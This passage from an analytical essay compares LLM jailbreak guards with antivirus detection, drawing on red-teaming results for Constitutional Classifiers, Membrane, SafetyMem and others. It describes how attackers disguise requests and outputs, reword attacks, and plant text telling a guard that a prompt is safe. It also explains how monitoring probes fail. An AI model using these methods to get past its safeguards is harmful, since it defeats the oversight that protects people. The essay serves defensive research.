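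SafetyMem's rules fit premise 2 even less well. The language model receives them with every prompt, whether or not the prompt resembles a past attack, so an attacker can't avoid them by evading the search. They are closer to heuristic detection, and a person could have written most of them without seeing the jailbreaks that led to them.

One disadvantage of using a language model to give the verdict is that it can retrieve a relevant entry and still accept the attacker's story. A signature scanner reports a match regardless of what else is in the file. Membrane's guard accepted the ivory request as legitimate research, although the store already had cells on persuasion.

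Choi and colleagues timed several guards on the same hardware. RAD made 11 calls to a language model for each prompt and took 6.3 seconds on average. Membrane made only two calls but took 12.9 seconds, because they involved more text. Without its critic, Membrane took 2.3 seconds and was slightly less accurate. Searching the store needs no call to a language model, so it makes sense to check for known attacks first and save the slower methods for prompts that remain unclear. IMAG and antivirus products both work in this order.

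## What stays constant when a jailbreak is reworded

Emulation worked against polymorphic viruses because it exposed the constant body hidden by their encryption. That body was the virus's *invariant*, or what all variants of an attack must share to work. A jailbreak has no encrypted body, but the nearest equivalents are the underlying request, the strategy that disguises the request, and the harmful output the attacker wants.

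### The underlying request

People who reword a jailbreak usually still want the same answer. A guard can therefore restate each prompt as a plain request and judge the restatement, roughly as RAD does when it infers the hidden request. A hundred different role-plays might all reduce to one question about building a weapon, which a single rule would cover.

This only works if the guard understands the prompt. In a *reconstruction attack*, the user breaks a harmful question into pieces, scatters them through something harmless, such as a long computer program, and has the model put them back together. A small guard may be unable to reassemble a question that the larger model behind it can, as the proof by Ball and colleagues would suggest. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained guards of five sizes on the same amount of data and found that the larger ones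 were consistently more robust.

Attackers can also change the request itself. Sharma and colleagues paid people to attack a guarded model (red-teaming), and one of the two most successful methods was to replace a harmful question with a related, harmless-looking one. For example, attackers asked how to extract "protein" instead of a named toxin. A guard could restate the new question perfectly and still detect nothing harmful. However, a vaguer question tends to get the attacker a less useful answer.

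Ambiguous intent is a harder problem. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from those it always aims to block, such as writing ransomware, to those it aims to allow, such as debugging. One group in between covers the work of penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and find weaknesses. A tester and a criminal may send the same request. They differ in who they are and whether they have permission, but neither fact is in the prompt, so restating the prompt can't help. Biology has similar cases. Anthropic notes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

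In June 2026, people disagreed about whether a request was harmful even though they knew exactly what it was. Amazon researchers got Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government put export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone for more than two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the same behaviour routine defensive work.

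### The attack strategy

If an attacker rewrites a jailbreak so that the model plays a wizard instead of a pirate, the prompt is still a role-play. A guard can therefore try to recognise the strategy, as Membrane does with its fixed list of eight strategies. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) look for strategies in a model's activations. They wrote prompts that varied the goal and the framing separately, then trained a module to split the activations into a part for each. Their detector, FrameShield, ignores the goal and flags unusual framing. It improved detection on several families of models.

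But most strategies have innocent uses. Novelists write role-plays and programmers encode text, so a guard that blocked either would block many harmless prompts. A strategy is a better target when ordinary users have little reason to use it. Sharma and colleagues, for example, trained their guard to block prompts that set up a code for the model's answer.

Attackers can also drop a strategy once it stops working. None of the successful attacks on the guard in *Constitutional Classifiers* used well-known universal jailbreaks, although these still worked on models without such a guard. The red-teamers instead reworded the request or asked for very long answers. A virus writer couldn't replace a virus's body as easily, because the result would be a different virus.

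### The harmful output

The output is the hardest of the three for an attacker to do without. An attacker who wants instructions gets them only when the model writes them, whatever the prompt looks like. Output screening thus corresponds to behaviour monitoring, which watches what a program does and ignores what it looks like.

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations while it writes an answer carry a stronger and steadier sign of danger than the prompt does. The guard monitors these activations and triggers a closer check only if the risk stays high for a while. It stopped 95% of attacks on average across 12 types of jailbreak, with a false refusal rate below 1.5%.

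An output guard can act only after the model has started to answer, just as a behaviour monitor can act only after a program has started to run. Many output guards therefore check the answer as the model writes it and cut it off partway, which they must do immediately. During the red-teaming for *Constitutional Classifiers*, a software error let through up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the guard had flagged an answer. One participant seemed to have beaten the system until the researchers found the error.

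Attackers can disguise the output as well as the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the model called chemicals "food flavorings" or answered in riddles. A guard needs to see both the prompt and the output to tell what the words stand for, as with the secret codes that Glukhov and colleagues considered.

Such disguises make the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of this kind on Claude Opus 4, using graduate-level science questions with four options each. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other, not far above the 25% it would get by guessing. Polymorphic encryption did not impair viruses in this way, because a decrypted virus runs as well as one that was never encrypted. But the gap between the two scores suggests that some disguises impair the model much less than others,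 and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find better ones.

Output screening also fails when a user combines harmless answers from separate conversations, so the provider has to examine those conversations together. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented guards that screen output are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The first version, from 2025, used two classifiers, neither of which searched a store of past attacks. One read the prompt, and the other scored the answer after every token and stopped it if the score passed a threshold.

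The name comes from the guard's *constitution*, a list of plain-language rules about what to block and allow. It allows explaining high-school chemistry, for instance, but not acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes example prompts and answers for each rule, and other steps translate them, paraphrase them and wrap them in known jailbreak techniques. The classifiers train on the results, so they learn to recognise the harm described in the constitution in different forms.

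Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype with about 183 active red-teamers, who spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions, even though an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's to count. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for use in a product.

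The second set of results came from a more practical version that covered chemical weapons. The researchers tested it automatically, including on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques left out of its training. The guarded model refused 95% of these attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The guard added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in the sample of 5,000 conversations. This low refusal rate does not apply to the guard that survived the red-teaming, which was a different version.

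### The 2026 versions

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports on human red-teaming of a practical first-generation system and three successors. It counts an attack as high-risk if the attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Attempts by red-teamers | High-risk attacks found | Real traffic refused | Added computing cost, first system = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
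| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| A probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Four of the 13 attacks on the first system got it to answer all eight questions, so they were universal jailbreaks. Red-teamers found one against the second system after 100 hours. Participants in the bounty programme found none against the third, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Nobody has reported one against the fourth.

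The *probe* in the fourth system scores each token with a learned weighted sum of the protected model's activations, much as a heuristic scanner adds up points. During training, it averages the scores of the last 16 tokens so that one odd word can't cause a refusal. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.4, which counts as harmless.

If the probe's running score is too high, the system passes the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and combines the two:

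final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. This is below the threshold of 0, so the answer goes through. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of all exchanges to the classifier, and the system refused 0.05% of all exchanges.

A probe reads activations that the model has to compute anyway, so it adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs roughly 20,000 times less computation per token than even a small separate classifier. It also partly solves the problem of the less capable guard, because it can look for the trace that a disguised request may leave in the protected model's activations. In effect, the protected model serves as the emulator, so it can't differ from the real target as an antivirus emulator might. However, the probe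 raised more false alarms than the separate classifiers on harmless scientific questions.

The evidence that each system was more robust than the last is weaker than the table suggests, because the red-teamers found so few attacks. If the second system had been no better than the first, they would have found about 4.2 high-risk attacks on average in 226,000 attempts, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The same calculation for the fourth system gives an average of 3.7 attacks and about a one in nine chance of finding at most one. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and payments changed over time. All three successors did better than the first, which makes a real improvement likely, but the order among the three is uncertain.

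The reduction in computation is much clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the fourth system adds about 1% to computation. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the 2025 figure of 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the first-generation system in the table, which refused 0.073%, the drop is only about a third.

### Where these safeguards stand now

Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with a broader set of classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other areas. According to SC Media, these also work in two stages, first checking the model's activations and then running a classifier. When they flag a request in Anthropic's apps, a weaker model answers it and the user is notified. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes genuine attacks, so it is only an upper limit on the rate of false alarms, as The Hacker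 News (2026) notes.

An outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic says that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and that it aims to make them require enough time and resources that they can be detected before anyone uses them at scale.

Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. After the Amazon report, it trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flagged more routine coding. In biology, it rewrote the constitution in August to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for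 Fable 5.1, from September, reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

The current model still has the classifiers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for access to Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards. Checking the user helps with requests whose intent isn't clear from the prompt.

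### How prompts differ from program files

A program has an exact meaning, because a processor does the same thing with the same instructions every time. Prompts lack this exactness, so a guard model has to judge what they mean. That judgement can be wrong in ways that decrypting malware can't, which favours the attacker.

The same vagueness makes variants of a jailbreak less reliable. A metamorphic engine swaps instructions for exact equivalents, so a copy should work as well as the original if the engine has no bugs. Someone who rewords a jailbreak can't be sure that the model will still comply or that its answer will still be useful. Premise 3, that attackers can produce variants more easily than defenders can store them, is therefore weaker for jailbreaks than for viruses.

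A missed jailbreak may also do less damage than a missed virus. One undetected virus can infect a whole computer, whereas building a weapon takes many steps, and a jailbreak might help with only some of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step process is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation is valid only if the steps are independent, and it doesn't apply where a single answer is enough, as it might be for some cyberattacks.

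False alarms can also do less harm with a guard model than with antivirus software. An antivirus product that wrongly blocks a program leaves the user without it, but a guard can send the prompt to a weaker model, which is often good enough. Anthropic can therefore use a wider safety margin than an antivirus company could, although a biologist who needs the stronger model doesn't benefit from this.

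The most important difference may be where attackers can practise. A malware author can install an antivirus product on a private machine and alter a file until the product stops detecting it. If the machine is offline, nobody else can see the attempts. To practise against a guard on a company's servers, an attacker has to send the attempts to the company, which can log them and close the account. Red-teamers needed 198,000 attempts to find one high-risk attack on the fourth system in the table. If a company closed each account after 100 attempts, that would take 1,980 accounts. A real company might not notice so quickly, and many attempts would look innocent, but the company could still see them all.

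When Anthropic's classifiers block a request from a developer's software, the reply includes the category of the refusal (Anthropic, 2026). Honest developers need this information, but attackers can also learn from it immediately which kind of classifier they have to get around.

Defenders lose their advantage when a model has open weights, because anyone can download it, test attacks in private and run it without the guard. If the guard has open weights, an attacker can test attacks on it privately even when the model it protects runs on a company's servers, just as malware writers can with antivirus software. A probe is harder to test against because it reads the activations of one particular model, which the company can keep private.

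Open models also limit what a guard on a closed model can achieve. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, all eight other models it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series with open weights. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity accordingly gives the lowest rating to any jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do. As open models improve, more of what a closed model's guard blocks will be available without a guard.

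## Do stored attacks protect against unseen ones?

A memory store is only useful if its entries also cover prompts that nobody has stored yet. Researchers can test this at three levels of difficulty:

- In a rewording test, the guard has stored examples of one type of jailbreak and faces new prompts of that type. The new prompts may ask for something different or alter the trick slightly.
- In a withheld-attack test, the store contains no examples of that type.
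- In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the guard and changes the attack until it gets through.

Virus scanners face the same three situations. A scanner has to detect a new copy of a known virus, a virus from an unknown family, and a virus that its author altered until that scanner no longer detected it. For guards with a memory store, there is less evidence from the harder tests.

### New wordings of a known attack

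The closest comparison of signature-like and learned defences is RapidResponseBench, which Peng, Michael and colleagues built around much weaker models than today's (*Rapid Response*, 2024). They ran six jailbreak strategies on 100 harmful requests to produce examples for the defences to learn from. They then tested the defences on the same strategies with 100 new requests, and on modified strategies with another 100. For instance, one modified strategy hid requests in Morse code instead of simple ciphers, and another hid them in a paragraph of text instead of tables or computer scripts.

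Each defence started with only a few successful jailbreaks per strategy. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of them, aimed at various harmful requests, and the defences learned from these as well. Peng and colleagues call this step *proliferation*.

| Defence | How it works | Effect of modifying the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | Blocks any prompt that matches a pattern written by a language model | Large loss of protection |
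| Embedding classifier | Scores the prompt's embedding with a simple learned formula | Large loss |
| Retrieved examples | Shows a guard model the five most similar stored jailbreaks | Smaller loss |
| Fine-tuned guard | Retrains the guard model on the jailbreaks and on harmless prompts | Smaller loss |
| Defensive reminder | Adds a stored warning to the user's prompt | Sometimes better protection |

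The fine-tuned guard did best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the same strategies and 93.6% on modified ones. The share of the original success rate that remained was about 16 times as large for the modified strategies (6.4%) as for the same ones (0.4%).

The text patterns, which are much like signatures with wildcards, also worked well on previously seen strategies. One example of each strategy was enough to cut the attack success rate more than 15-fold. But the patterns lost much more of their effect on modified strategies than the fine-tuned guard did, as signatures do when a virus changes its code.

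Of the five defences, the one that retrieves examples is most like a guard with a memory store. It worked better against modified strategies than the text patterns or the embedding classifier did, probably because it used a language model to make the decision. But it stopped fewer attacks than the fine-tuned guard did with the same number of examples. Peng and colleagues present most of these comparisons as graphs, with few exact figures.

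Much of the fine-tuned guard's success came from the imitations. With one real example per strategy, an average of 12% of attacks succeeded across both tests, but adding 1,000 imitations per strategy cut that to about 1.3%. For the text patterns and the embedding classifier, the rate fell by only about half. The imitations didn't have to be very good. One was supposed to ask for bomb-making instructions but asked how to build an emergency warning device. A defender can therefore cover more attacks by inventing variants as well as collecting them, although a guard has to be able to generalise to benefit fully.

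Choi and colleagues ran a rewording test with newer attacks. Their guard, Membrane, learned from 80 harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts. They then tested it on 320 new harmful requests in each of six types of jailbreak. They also tested RAD, which retrieves known attacks to infer a prompt's hidden request and strategy, and GuardReasoner, a fine-tuned guard without a memory store. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that each guard let through. These percentages somewhat overstate the danger, because the protected model might have refused some of the prompts that got through.

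| Type of jailbreak | GuardReasoner | RAD | Membrane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 21.3 | 36.9 | 16.0 |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 30.9 | 45.9 | 22.3 |
| Branching search for a prompt (TAP) | 29.1 | 30.0 | 8.2 |
| Request hidden in a routine task (ReNeLLM) | 60.6 | 11.3 | 0.3 |
| Reversed text (FlipAttack) | 7.8 | 31.3 | 0.0 |
| Mixture of automatically found strategies (AutoDAN-Turbo) | 19.1 | 60.6 | 20.5 |
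| Average | 28.1 | 36.0 | 11.2 |

Membrane stopped nearly all the attacks with a distinctive form, such as reversed text. It did worse on persuasion attacks, which read like ordinary requests with good reasons behind them. RAD let through more attacks on average than GuardReasoner, so storing examples of an attack doesn't guarantee that a guard will recognise the next one. However, RAD also refused about half as many harmless prompts, and a more cautious setting might have stopped more attacks. The developers of a competing guard ran the test, which is another reason not to treat its results for RAD as conclusive.

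The results also depend on which language model runs the guard. Choi and colleagues ran Membrane on three sizes of Qwen3. Persuasion attacks got through 12.5% of the time with 32 billion parameters, 22.3% with 8 billion and 66.9% with 4 billion. The smallest model may have written worse entries, applied them badly or both. Wang and colleagues, who developed SafetyMem, found that small models became more robust when they used patterns and rules that stronger models had written. A company could therefore build the store with an expensive model and run the guard on a cheap one.

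Requests to AI agents were harder to judge. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, Membrane let through 53.2% of persuasion attacks even though it had learned from attacks of that type. An agent with no guard accepted 96% of them.

Wang and colleagues report that five well-known types of jailbreak had success rates between 0.01% and 0.04% against SafetyMem. They removed any test prompt that was also in the store, but the test and the store both included "DAN" jailbreaks, which tell the model to play a character without rules. The DAN result therefore doesn't show how well SafetyMem protects against types of jailbreak it hasn't stored. The rates are also surprisingly precise, since 0.01% means one success in 10,000 attempts and the paper doesn't give the number of attempts.

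A harder set of 483 prompts with well-hidden intent is more informative. SafetyMem let 10% to 18% of these attacks succeed, depending on the protected model, compared with 84% to 89% without a defence. The prompts came from a different collection than the stored attacks, which makes this a harder test than simple rewording. But Wang and colleagues didn't check whether the prompts used different strategies, so it isn't a true test of withheld attacks.

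### How many examples a guard needs

Membrane got most of its improvement from a few examples. Seven pairs of prompts were enough on HarmBench, the set of harmful requests behind the table above. On AgentHarm, the first eight pairs provided 7.3 of the 10.7 points it gained in F1.

This would be expected if each entry covers many prompts. But the test contained only six types of jailbreak, along with undisguised requests, so there was little variety to learn. A guard could reach its best score on such a test with few entries and still need many more in real use, where some strategies are rare.

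SafetyMem needed more examples in its tests. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate was 65.5% after SafetyMem had learned from 10 jailbreaks and 14.3% after 100. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate fell from 58.9% to 26.7%. These results suggest that a handful of examples isn't always enough, but they don't show that Membrane learns faster, because the two guards were tested on different prompts.

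### Attacks of a kind missing from the store

If ASR is the attack success rate and FRR the false refusal rate, the formula for F1 is

F1 = 2(1 − ASR)(1 − FRR) / [(1 − ASR) + (1 − FRR)].

A guard that stops 60% of attacks and allows 96% of harmless prompts scores about 74. One that allows everything scores 0.

Choi and colleagues let Membrane learn from one type of jailbreak at a time, then tested how well its entries worked against the other types. On HarmBench, its average F1 was 92.8 on the type it had learned and 80.8 on the others, so it kept 87% of its score. On AgentHarm, the averages were 79.0 and 69.5, so it kept 88%.

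These percentages overstate how well the memory generalizes, because the guard can stop some attacks without it. In a separate experiment, the guard scored 60.5 on HarmBench with an empty store. The memory therefore added about 32 points on the attack type it had learned and about 20 on other types, so roughly 63% of the benefit carried over.

On AgentHarm, the guard scored 71.5 with an empty store, slightly higher than its 69.5 with memories of a different attack. The memories may not have helped against other attacks at all. The comparison is rough because the empty-store experiment also included undisguised requests and used a later version of the system.

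In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues left one type of jailbreak out of Membrane's memory and let the guard learn from the other five, using 28 pairs of prompts on HarmBench and eight on AgentHarm. They first froze the memory and measured how many attacks of the missing type got through. They then let the guard keep learning as such attacks arrived, but it had to judge each prompt before learning from it. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

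| Missing type | HarmBench, frozen | HarmBench, after learning | AgentHarm, frozen | AgentHarm, after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 17.2 | 16.4 | 42.0 | 23.2 |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 46.6 | 27.0 | 73.9 | 34.5 |
| TAP | 15.9 | 8.0 | 27.8 | 14.3 |
| ReNeLLM | 13.4 | 3.2 | 31.2 | 1.8 |
| FlipAttack | 15.0 | 0.7 | 33.0 | 6.5 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 32.8 | 20.7 | 53.4 | 39.9 |
| Average | 23.5 | 12.7 | 43.6 | 20.0 |

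Only the frozen columns measure protection against a type of attack missing from the guard's stored examples. By the end of the live run, the guard had received up to 320 attacks of that type on HarmBench and 176 on AgentHarm, so the later figures are closer to a test of whether it catches reworded versions of known attacks. Even then, 27% of persuasion attacks on HarmBench still succeeded.

The frozen memory gave substantial protection on HarmBench. The guard let through 52.8% of attacks with an empty store, in the separate experiment, and 23.5% with memories of other attack types. With all six types in the store, it let through 11.2%, although Membrane had also learned from more pairs in that test. On AgentHarm, the frozen memory's average F1 was 68.8, again no better than the guard's score with an empty store, perhaps because eight pairs were too few.

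Some of the missing types resembled attacks still in the store. PAIR and TAP, for example, both use a language model to rewrite a prompt repeatedly in response to the target's answers. When PAIR was missing, the guard could still use the stored TAP examples, which may be why its rate of 17.2% was so close to the 16.0% with PAIR in the store. The store had no type that similar to persuasion, whose success rate on HarmBench was about twice as high when it was missing.

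Choi and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model behind Membrane on the same examples, leaving out one type of attack each time. On HarmBench, the fine-tuned guard let through 0.9% of attacks of the missing type, far fewer than Membrane did even after learning from live attacks. But it refused 17.5% to 20.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 3.6% to 5.4% for Membrane. Choi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made the guard more likely to refuse prompts in general, without teaching it to recognise the missing type.

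The fine-tuned guard in RapidResponseBench did not have this problem. Peng and colleagues trained it on thousands of harmless prompts and adjusted its threshold to keep refusals at their earlier level. Fine-tuning can therefore generalise well, but it seems to need far more data than the few dozen examples Membrane used.

MAAG, the guard later renamed IMAG, also provides some evidence on unseen attacks. It searches stored activations and then simulates a response. *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) reports that MAAG was about 85% accurate on jailbreaks it had never seen, while detectors that don't learn after deployment missed more than 20%. The improvement may be modest, since MAAG was still wrong about 15% of the time.

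The 85% is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the stored attacks contributed. When Leng and colleagues switched off the simulation in tests on one protected model, the memory search of stored activations caught 95% of the jailbreaks from an automated tool called AutoDAN, but only 3% of requests translated into Zulu.

### Do jailbreaks reuse a finite set of tactics?

A stored attack could help against an unseen one if both were made from the same parts. Choi and colleagues based Membrane's list of strategies on this idea. They cite *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas et al., ICLR 2026) as evidence that new jailbreaks mostly recombine a finite set of techniques. Dabas and colleagues reconstructed unseen attacks from small combinations of skills from earlier ones.

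Their method, dictionary learning, generally works like this. Suppose that each skill is a list of numbers, *s*₁ to *s*ₘ, and that *a* is the list for a new attack. The method looks for weights such that

*a* ≈ *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*s*ₘ,

with nearly all the weights equal to zero. A jailbreak that asked a fictional doctor to answer in code might need only the skills for role-play and encoding. If a few old skills are enough to reproduce *a* closely, the attack contains little that is new.

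This would greatly reduce the number of entries a memory store needs. If there were 40 tactics and every jailbreak combined three of them, there would be 9,880 possible combinations. A guard that recognised only whole combinations would need an entry for each, while a guard that recognised individual tactics would need 40. A 41st tactic would create 780 new combinations, but each would also contain two tactics that the guard already recognised.

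The saving would be smaller in practice, because a tactic such as role-play is usually harmless. The guard has to recognise when someone is using the tactic to get something harmful, and combining tactics can make that harder to see.

Reconstructing an attack is also easier than detecting it. The researcher already knows that the prompt is a jailbreak and only has to describe it. With a large enough dictionary of skills, the researcher could describe almost any prompt as some combination of them. The withheld-attack results on HarmBench support the hypothesis more strongly, because the guard had to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

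Attackers also may not keep reusing tactics as they have in the past. People who write jailbreaks learn from published ones, and they have little reason to invent a tactic while the old ones still work. They would have much more reason to if guards covered every known tactic. Virus writers moved from encryption to polymorphism and then to metamorphism under similar pressure. A finite set of known tactics would still help defenders, because guards could cover it and force attackers into the harder work of inventing new ones, but it wouldn't permanently limit what attackers could try.

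Ming, Chen and colleagues, who have a guard in commercial use, are more pessimistic about memory stores. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (August 2026), they write that guards with a memory have to encounter an attack before they can store it, and that these guards "generalize weakly to its variants". They make this claim in their review of earlier research, and their main experiments don't include a guard with a memory store. The only competing guard in those experiments that adapts to new attacks does so by fine-tuning.

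Ming and colleagues' claim is probably right about guards that store raw prompts, because raw prompts helped far less than descriptions of attacks in Membrane's tests. The claim is too sweeping for guards that store descriptions, at least on HarmBench. The evidence on AgentHarm is much closer to it.

One of their results also suggests that learning about other attacks may not help a guard much against an unseen one. Their fine-tuned guard had an F1 score of 58 on requests disguised in mathematical notation. Learning about five other threats raised the score to only 69, and training on the disguise then raised it to 97. But only two of those five threats were jailbreak techniques, and the other three were harmful topics, so this is a weak test of whether learning some jailbreak techniques helps against others.

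### Attackers who adapt to the guard

Adaptive attackers have often beaten defences that did well in other tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 recent defences, although the success rates originally reported for most of those defences were near zero. Peng and colleagues note that people have publicly broken state-of-the-art defences within hours of their release.

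The tests of Membrane did not include this kind of attacker. PAIR and TAP adapted to the protected model's answers, but not to the guard's decisions. Choi and colleagues used the same attacker against every defence, which makes the comparison fair but gives the attacker no chance to learn what a particular guard misses. RAD's results in these tests have the same limitation.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't model an attacker who has both the guard's instructions and its memory store. Such an attacker could target the conditions under which Membrane allows a prompt. Those conditions reduce false refusals, but they also describe what a harmful request would have to resemble to get through.

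SafetyMem hasn't had an adaptive test either. Wang and colleagues had a language model attack the guard while building its store, but they didn't repeat the attack on the finished guard to measure how often it failed. The main tests of MAAG also used prompts written for the protected models, and no attacker targeted the guard.

RapidResponseBench imitates adaptation by modifying each attack strategy, but Peng and colleagues chose the modifications themselves, and the attacker couldn't respond to the defences. They warn that attackers who knew how a defence learned might find ways to exploit it. One attack never got past the original guard until Peng and colleagues added text telling the guard that the prompt was safe. A guard that uses a language model may follow instructions in the prompt it is supposed to judge.

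Even without any special knowledge of the guard, an attacker who can choose the type of jailbreak and try repeatedly will do better than the averages suggest. Membrane let through 11.2% of attacks on HarmBench on average, but 22.3% of persuasion attacks. If an attacker sent five persuasion prompts and each had an independent 22.3% chance, the probability that at least one got through would be

1 − 0.777⁵ ≈ 72%.

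Real attempts aren't independent. A guard that has rejected a request is likely to reject similar wordings, which makes repeated attempts less useful. But an attacker can learn from each refusal and adjust the next prompt.

A perfect score on a fixed test doesn't guarantee that a guard model will stop every attack. Membrane stopped all the reversed-text attacks on HarmBench, but the test had only 320 prompts, and Choi and colleagues calculate that the true success rate of such attacks could be as high as 1.2%. At that rate, an attacker would need about 83 attempts on average to get one prompt through.

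## False alarms and poisoning as the store grows

A defender can catch more unseen attacks by making each stored entry cover more variants, but broader entries also match more of the harmless files and prompts that resemble attacks.

A signature becomes broader when an analyst replaces some of its bytes with wildcards. With four wildcards, an eight-byte signature matches about 4.3 billion different strings instead of one. It is then as likely as a four-byte signature to match harmless software by accident.

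An exemplar matches a wider range of prompts when the defender lowers the similarity threshold. For embeddings of three numbers, as in the pirate example, a threshold of 0.9 covers 5% of all possible directions and a threshold of 0.8 covers 10%. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so the same change enlarges the region by a far greater factor. How many false alarms this adds depends on where harmless prompts lie, and harmless questions about security or medicine can lie very close to attacks.

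False alarms also increase as the store grows. Suppose a guard blocks every prompt that matches an entry, and each entry wrongly matches one harmless prompt in 100,000, independently of the others. With *m* entries, the guard blocks a share of 1 − 0.99999^*m* of harmless prompts, which is 0.2% for 200 entries and 9.5% for 10,000. Real entries overlap in the prompts they match, so the share would probably rise more slowly. A guard that uses a language model to read the entries can also disregard a bad match.

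### The McAfee update of April 2010

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released an update meant to detect a virus called W32/Wecorl.a. The update also flagged svchost.exe, a core Windows file. Microsoft (2010) warned customers that once McAfee's scanner quarantined the file, the computer would restart repeatedly. The fault affected Windows XP with Service Pack 3. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010) adds that the fault apparently affected only users who had turned on a scanning setting that was off by default.

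*Follow-up* (Jason, 2010), a blog post about a question session with a McAfee engineer, says that the detection rule was too broad and caught svchost.exe as well as the virus. McAfee's tests missed the error because another engineer had changed the test environment to match a government defence customer's, and nobody had changed it back, according to the post. McAfee's public statement, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*, also blamed a recent change to the test environment.

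McAfee wouldn't say how many computers were affected, only that the fault had hit less than half of one percent of its business customers. Some outsiders guessed as many as 300,000 machines. The two figures are compatible, since half of one percent of McAfee's 60 million business users is 300,000.

About a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed elective surgery and stopped treating non-trauma patients in their emergency rooms, according to Fox News (2015). Police in Kentucky had to shut down the computers in their patrol cars. At one multinational company, 50,000 PCs kept restarting, and a technician had to repair each one by hand (InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup*). IEEE Spectrum cites an estimate by the head of a security firm that each repair took 30 minutes, which comes to 25,000 hours of work for that company.

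The rule did so much damage because it matched a file that every affected computer had and needed. A bad exemplar wouldn't disable anyone's computer, but if it matched a common kind of request, it could make a guard refuse such requests for every user at once.

### When attacks are rare

Even a low false refusal rate can produce far more wrong blocks than right ones. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its guard blocks 90% of the attacks and 4% of the harmless prompts. The guard then blocks 900 attacks and 39,960 harmless prompts, so only about 2% of its blocks are right.

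In general, if a share *p* of prompts are attacks, the guard catches a share *d* of them and it refuses a share *f* of harmless prompts, then the share of its blocks that are right is

*pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

Catching every attack would raise the share of blocks that are correct only from 2.2% to 2.4%. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false refusal rate would have to fall from 4% to about 0.09%.

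The guard in this example performs much like Membrane, which let through 11.2% of attacks on HarmBench and refused 3.9% of harmless prompts. HarmBench tests like this one use equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so about 96% of the prompts Membrane blocked were harmful. If only one prompt in a thousand were an attack, about 2% of blocked prompts would be harmful at the same rates. F1 doesn't reflect this difference because it weights the two rates equally. In the example, each one-point increase in attack success lets through 10 more attacks a day, while each one-point increase in false refusals blocks 9,990 more harmless prompts a day.

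False alarms could also damage the memory store. If the guard saved every blocked prompt as an attack, it would add about 44 harmless prompts for every real attack.

### False refusals in Membrane's tests

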